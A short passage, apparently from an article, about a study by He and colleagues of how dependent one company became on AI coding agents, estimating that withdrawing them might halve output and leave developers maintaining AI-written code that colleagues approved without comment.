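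People can still program without agents, though more slowly. If the company that He and colleagues studied had withdrawn its AI tools in April 2026, its output might have fallen by about half, even if its developers had lost none of their skill. The developers would also have had to maintain a lot of AI-written code that colleagues had approved without comment.
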